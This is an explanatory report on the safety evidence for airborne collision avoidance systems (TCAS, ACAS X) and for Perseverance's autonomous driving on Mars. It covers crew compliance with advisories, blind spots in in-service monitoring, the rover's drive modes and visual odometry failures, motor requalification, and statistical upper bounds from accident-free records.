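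### One collision in 650 million flight hours

Between 1970 and 2025, jet traffic grew eightfold while the rate of mid-air collisions per flight hour fell by a factor of nearly 100. TCAS deserves some of the credit, but the record does not show how much. Let e be the number of dangerous encounters per flight hour, p the probability that such an encounter ends in a collision without an avoidance system, and r the ratio by which the system reduces that probability. The collision rate is then

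e × p × r.

Accident statistics measure only the product of e and r. Better air traffic control reduces e and TCAS reduces r, but a fall in either has the same effect on the product.

Several other protections improved over the same period. From the 1970s, aircraft transponders reported altitude to controllers' radar, which let computers on the ground warn controllers of conflicts. Improved transponders in the 1980s let radars track more aircraft in crowded airspace. Training and procedures changed too. Airlines adopted TCAS widely only from the mid-1990s, so it cannot explain any improvement before then.

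The simulated risk reductions that Katz and colleagues cite for TCAS, 8-fold with one aircraft equipped and 62-fold with both, don't settle how much of the improvement came from TCAS either. Dividing the 100-fold improvement by these figures leaves a factor of between 1.6 and 12.5 for everything else. But if traffic grew eightfold, aircraft flying at random in a fixed volume would each have eight times the collision risk. If nothing else had offset that growth, the total improvement would have been about 800-fold, and the other protections would account for a factor of between 13 and 100.

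The current rate is uncertain. It is a ten-year average probably based on a single collision, because the Potomac collision was the first mid-air collision involving a jet transport worldwide in nine years. One collision in 650 million hours is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true rate between one in 117 million hours and one in 26 billion.

Comparing collision rates for aircraft with and without an avoidance system does not isolate the system's effect. In US general aviation, which covers most private flying, few cockpits have such a system, and there is about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours, roughly 160 times the rate for jet transports. But private pilots also rely much more on seeing other aircraft and often fly in dense traffic around airports, so the gap reflects these differences as well as the avoidance system.

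### When pilots do not follow the advisory

The 8-fold reduction, a risk ratio of 0.125, would be too optimistic if it assumed a crew that always responds. Suppose that crews follow a share c of advisories and that an ignored advisory gives no protection. The risk ratio is then

0.125c + (1 − c).

With 80 per cent compliance, the remaining risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30, two-thirds of which comes from ignored advisories. The table extends the calculation to two equipped aircraft whose crews respond independently, taking the remaining risk as 0.016 if both respond and 0.125 if only one does.

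| Advisories followed | Risk ratio, one aircraft equipped | Risk ratio, both equipped |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.23 |

When crews follow 80 per cent of advisories, better training could lower the total ratio more than a better algorithm. Halving the system's own ratio to 0.0625 would lower the total from 0.30 to 0.25, while raising compliance to 90 per cent would lower it to 0.21. Crews would have to follow about 94 per cent of advisories to stay within the international limit of 0.18 for an intruder without a collision avoidance system.

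The 80 per cent is an illustration from the first worked example, not a measurement. EUROCONTROL's finding of inadequate compliance in Europe and the FAA testimony about compliance near the ground, both described earlier, concern real flights but do not give a single rate that applies to every encounter.

Assuming that pilots who don't follow an advisory get no protection is also a simplification. A pilot may lose little by ignoring an advisory when the other aircraft is in plain view and poses no danger, but one who manoeuvres against the advisory, as at Überlingen, can be worse off than with no system.

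Analysts can measure how well crews comply with resolution advisories because TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they issue one. Analysts can compare that message with the aircraft's climb or descent on radar, but they still have to decide what counts as compliance. A crew told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute might reach 1,200, or take eight seconds to begin instead of five. Another crew may have already been climbing for an unrelated reason, and would appear to comply without having reacted to the advisory.

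### What monitoring in service can miss

Regulators can also use these broadcasts to look for faults without waiting for a collision. The FAA's TCAS Operational Performance Assessment programme combines them with surveillance data on nearby aircraft to find what prompted each advisory. EUROCONTROL, aircraft operators and equipment makers do similar work. Katz and colleagues report that this monitoring revealed how TCAS's rules conflicted with the normal layout of traffic, which helped the developers of ACAS X remove many needless alerts.

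Needless alerts are the easiest fault to find this way because each one produces a message. If the system fails to issue an advisory when it should, there is no message to collect. The jet over the Potomac received no resolution advisory, so it would not have appeared in a search of these broadcasts even if the helicopter had narrowly missed it.

This matters for ACAS Xa because it gave no advisory to change the flight path in more of EUROCONTROL's very close encounters than TCAS did. To check such cases, the monitors would have to search radar data for aircraft that passed close together, whether or not either system issued an advisory.

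### Perseverance's distance record

Perseverance has driven farther than any other rover. It passed Opportunity's total with a 91-metre drive on 11 October 2026, its 2,006th sol, and NASA (2026) announced the record the next day. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) gives totals of 45.22 kilometres for Perseverance and 45.16 kilometres for Opportunity, which operated from 2004 to 2018.

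The most detailed breakdown of the driving ends earlier, at sol 1710 (11 December 2025). Maimone and colleagues give a total of 42.3 kilometres by then, but this is the distance the rover was commanded to drive. IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed a Marathon on Mars* gives the distance driven by the same day as 39.96 kilometres. Wheel slip may explain much of the gap. JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026) gives 14 June 2026 as the date the rover completed 42.195 kilometres, the length of a marathon.

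The table divides the commanded distance by drive mode.

| Drive mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Maps the ground and steers around hazards | 31.86 km | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Maps the ground and stops if it finds a hazard in its path | 0.26 km | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth | 9.91 km | 23.4% |

These distances add up to 42.02 kilometres, slightly less than the stated total.

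Perseverance averaged 93 metres an hour when it drove autonomously, avoiding hazards, and 82 metres an hour when it followed a path sent from Earth, although drivers may have used the second mode on harder ground. On earlier rovers, autonomous driving was 4 to 10 times slower overall, and the teams used it for less than 7 per cent of the distance, according to *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* by Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues. Perseverance's longest drive in one sol was 411.7 metres, on 19 June 2025, and it drove 403 of those metres autonomously.

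### What "90 per cent autonomous" counts

Maimone and colleagues also write that the rover did over 90 per cent of its driving autonomously, which seems to contradict the 75 per cent in their table. An earlier paper by Verma, Maimone and colleagues, *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, explains the difference. It counts driving as autonomous if the rover mapped the terrain, even if the rover then did not use the map and followed the path sent from Earth. As of sol 1265, the hazard-avoiding mode made up 75.1 per cent of the distance, guarded driving 0.6 per cent and unguarded driving with mapping 15.3 per cent, a total of 91.0 per cent.

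The broader figure is a reasonable measure of how often the rover's vision software was running, but not of the safety check, because it includes driving in which the rover mapped the terrain without using the map to avoid rocks. The onboard software could steer around a hazard or stop for one on only about 76 per cent of the distance. The Tribune's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* quotes project manager Steven Lee as saying that 90 per cent of drives happen autonomously, without human intervention. This is too broad, because people on Earth chose the exact path for part of that distance and set the goals for the rest.

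Drivers on Earth also decide where the rover can use its autonomy. In March and April 2022 Perseverance drove 5.06 kilometres in 31 sols, and the onboard software planned 94.8 per cent of the distance. Rankin and colleagues explain that planners had first chosen a longer route around a field of sand ripples because they expected more interrupted drives on the shorter route through it. The navigation software assesses only the shape of the ground, so people have to mark possible sand traps by hand. The campaign was therefore good evidence for ENav on ground that people had chosen for it, but it showed very little about how ENav performs on sand.

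In spring 2024, the rover could not drive autonomously for about two months, from sol 1096 to sol 1159, because the ground was too steep, too rocky or both. ENav rejected any position with a tilt above 16 degrees. Engineers had based that limit on the worst results of a test rover on pure sand dunes, and it had allowed nearly all the driving on the crater floor. On the new terrain, the limit made the check too cautious to use, so drivers guided the rover without the check. A conservative limit can therefore reduce the distance that the safety check covers.

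### Loose slopes and featureless ground

Perseverance met loose ground at the start of its climb to the crater rim, on Summerland Trail, a hill with a slope of 15 to 20 degrees. This part of the climb, sols 1283 to 1305, took place in September and October 2024. Maimone and colleagues give the year as 2025, but they correctly date sol 1289 to 4 October 2024 in the same paper.

Planners had expected this slope, mentioned earlier, to be easy. But the rover repeatedly stopped for excessive slip, even after the drivers had raised the slip limit. Rocks showing through the surface on the northern side suggested firmer ground there. The drivers backed the rover across the slope to reach it, and the rover then climbed to the top.

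Midtoya, the site the team abandoned, had no such way round. The rocks were small and loose, and slip exceeded 94 per cent on slopes of about 20 degrees, so the rover gained less than 6 centimetres for every metre its wheels turned. Climbing 10 metres would take more than 160 metres of wheel travel, which would also wear the motors. ACE does not check grip, but on both slopes the rover measured its slip and stopped the drives before the wheels dug in.

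Those measurements depend on visual odometry, which failed 34 times in late November and early December 2024 as Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground near the highest point of the climb. The surface was so plain that the software could not find features to track. One drive stopped after 21 failures in 50 metres.

Over the whole mission, visual odometry had succeeded 99.83 per cent of the time. The 34 failures on this 75-metre stretch were 42 per cent of the total, which implies about 81 failures in some 48,000 attempts. If failures were independent and equally likely everywhere, 75 metres of driving would produce about 0.14 failures. The mission average was accurate but useless for predicting failures on this stretch, because all the images showed the same bland ground and visual odometry failed on them for the same reason.

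The drivers then switched to the looser check, which needed one successful measurement every 20 metres. Failures continued for the first 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with more visible detail. The decision worked, but it replaced frequent measurements with an assumption about the soil, and the same kind of assumption had just proved wrong on Summerland Trail.

### From 20 kilometres to 100

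NASA designed Perseverance to drive 20 kilometres, and engineers tested its motors on Earth to twice that distance. The rover has now driven farther than that test covered, and NASA may want it to operate for another decade or more to support a mission that would collect its rock samples. Engineers therefore retested the motors for a planned total of 100 kilometres by running them for the equivalent of 150. The motors passed, though the test margin was smaller, at 1.5 times the planned distance instead of twice.

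This kind of test suits wear better than software faults or unexpected sand, because a motor wears out gradually and engineers can run a similar one on Earth for longer than the one on Mars will need to run. The test still has to reproduce how the rover uses its parts, and the retest showed that the rover was using its brakes much more than engineers had modelled. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) reported that the wheel actuators were certified for at least another 60 kilometres while brake tests continued. In October 2026 The Tribune described tests of the mobility mechanisms, to the equivalent of 150 to 300 kilometres, as still under way.

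Rocks had already reduced confidence in the brakes. From sol 896, after more than 20 kilometres without a steering fault, some of the rover's wheels jammed against rocks while turning. Verma and colleagues compare these rocks to icebergs because most of each one was firmly buried. Four of the jams led to a "hard brake", in which a brake closes while its motor is still turning too fast. This can seriously damage both the brake and the motor, so the mission allows each motor only five hard brakes in its lifetime. One steering motor had three within 156 sols.

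The cause was a change from Curiosity's design. To reduce the electronics needed, engineers had made pairs of brakes share one control channel, so the brake on a jammed motor could not close until the other motor had stopped too. Meanwhile, the jammed motor sprang backwards. The team changed nine software settings so that the rover would intervene earlier and slow the motor in a controlled way.

Maimone and colleagues report that this correction later caused the steering motors to stop with high-current faults on easy ground. The software no longer tracked the motors' movement after releasing them, so it sometimes drove them wrongly at the next start. The team fixed this by extending the tracking to 120 seconds. Testing the first correction had not revealed the problem, which appeared only after more driving on Mars.

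### What a clean record would prove

If Perseverance had driven 42.3 kilometres without a damaging contact, the 3/n rule would give a 95 per cent upper limit of one such contact per 14 kilometres, but the record does not clearly meet that condition. Wheels jammed against rocks, and the hard braking that followed could have damaged the motors. NASA has not reported a motor failure as a result, but the events used up part of a fixed allowance.

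The rover has driven 45.2 kilometres without a mission-ending accident. This gives an upper limit of one such accident per 15 kilometres. At that rate, the rover would have only about a 3 per cent chance of surviving the remaining 55 kilometres of its requalified range. There is no reason to think the true rate is that high, but the distance driven is too short to rule it out. To show by driving alone that the risk of a mission-ending accident over those 55 kilometres is no more than 1 per cent, a rover would first have to cover more than 16,000 kilometres without one.

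Only the 31.9 kilometres driven in the hazard-avoiding mode test the onboard safety check, which is whether ENav and ACE can choose a safe path. That distance alone gives an upper limit on the accident rate of one per 11 kilometres. The kilometres are also not independent samples, because much of the driving was on similar ground that planners selected.

The system has also changed while the record accumulated. New driving software with 14 changes to mobility came into use in August 2025. Engineers had removed motors from the test rover on Earth for the durability tests, so they could not finish testing some of the new features and left those switched off at first. In the same reporting period, 25 people left the team that drives the rover and operates its arm, and because of budget cuts the mission replaced only 40 per cent of them. Perseverance drove its early kilometres on the crater floor,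 under a 16-degree tilt limit and with a larger team marking the sand traps, so they are weaker evidence about the steeper drives it makes now.
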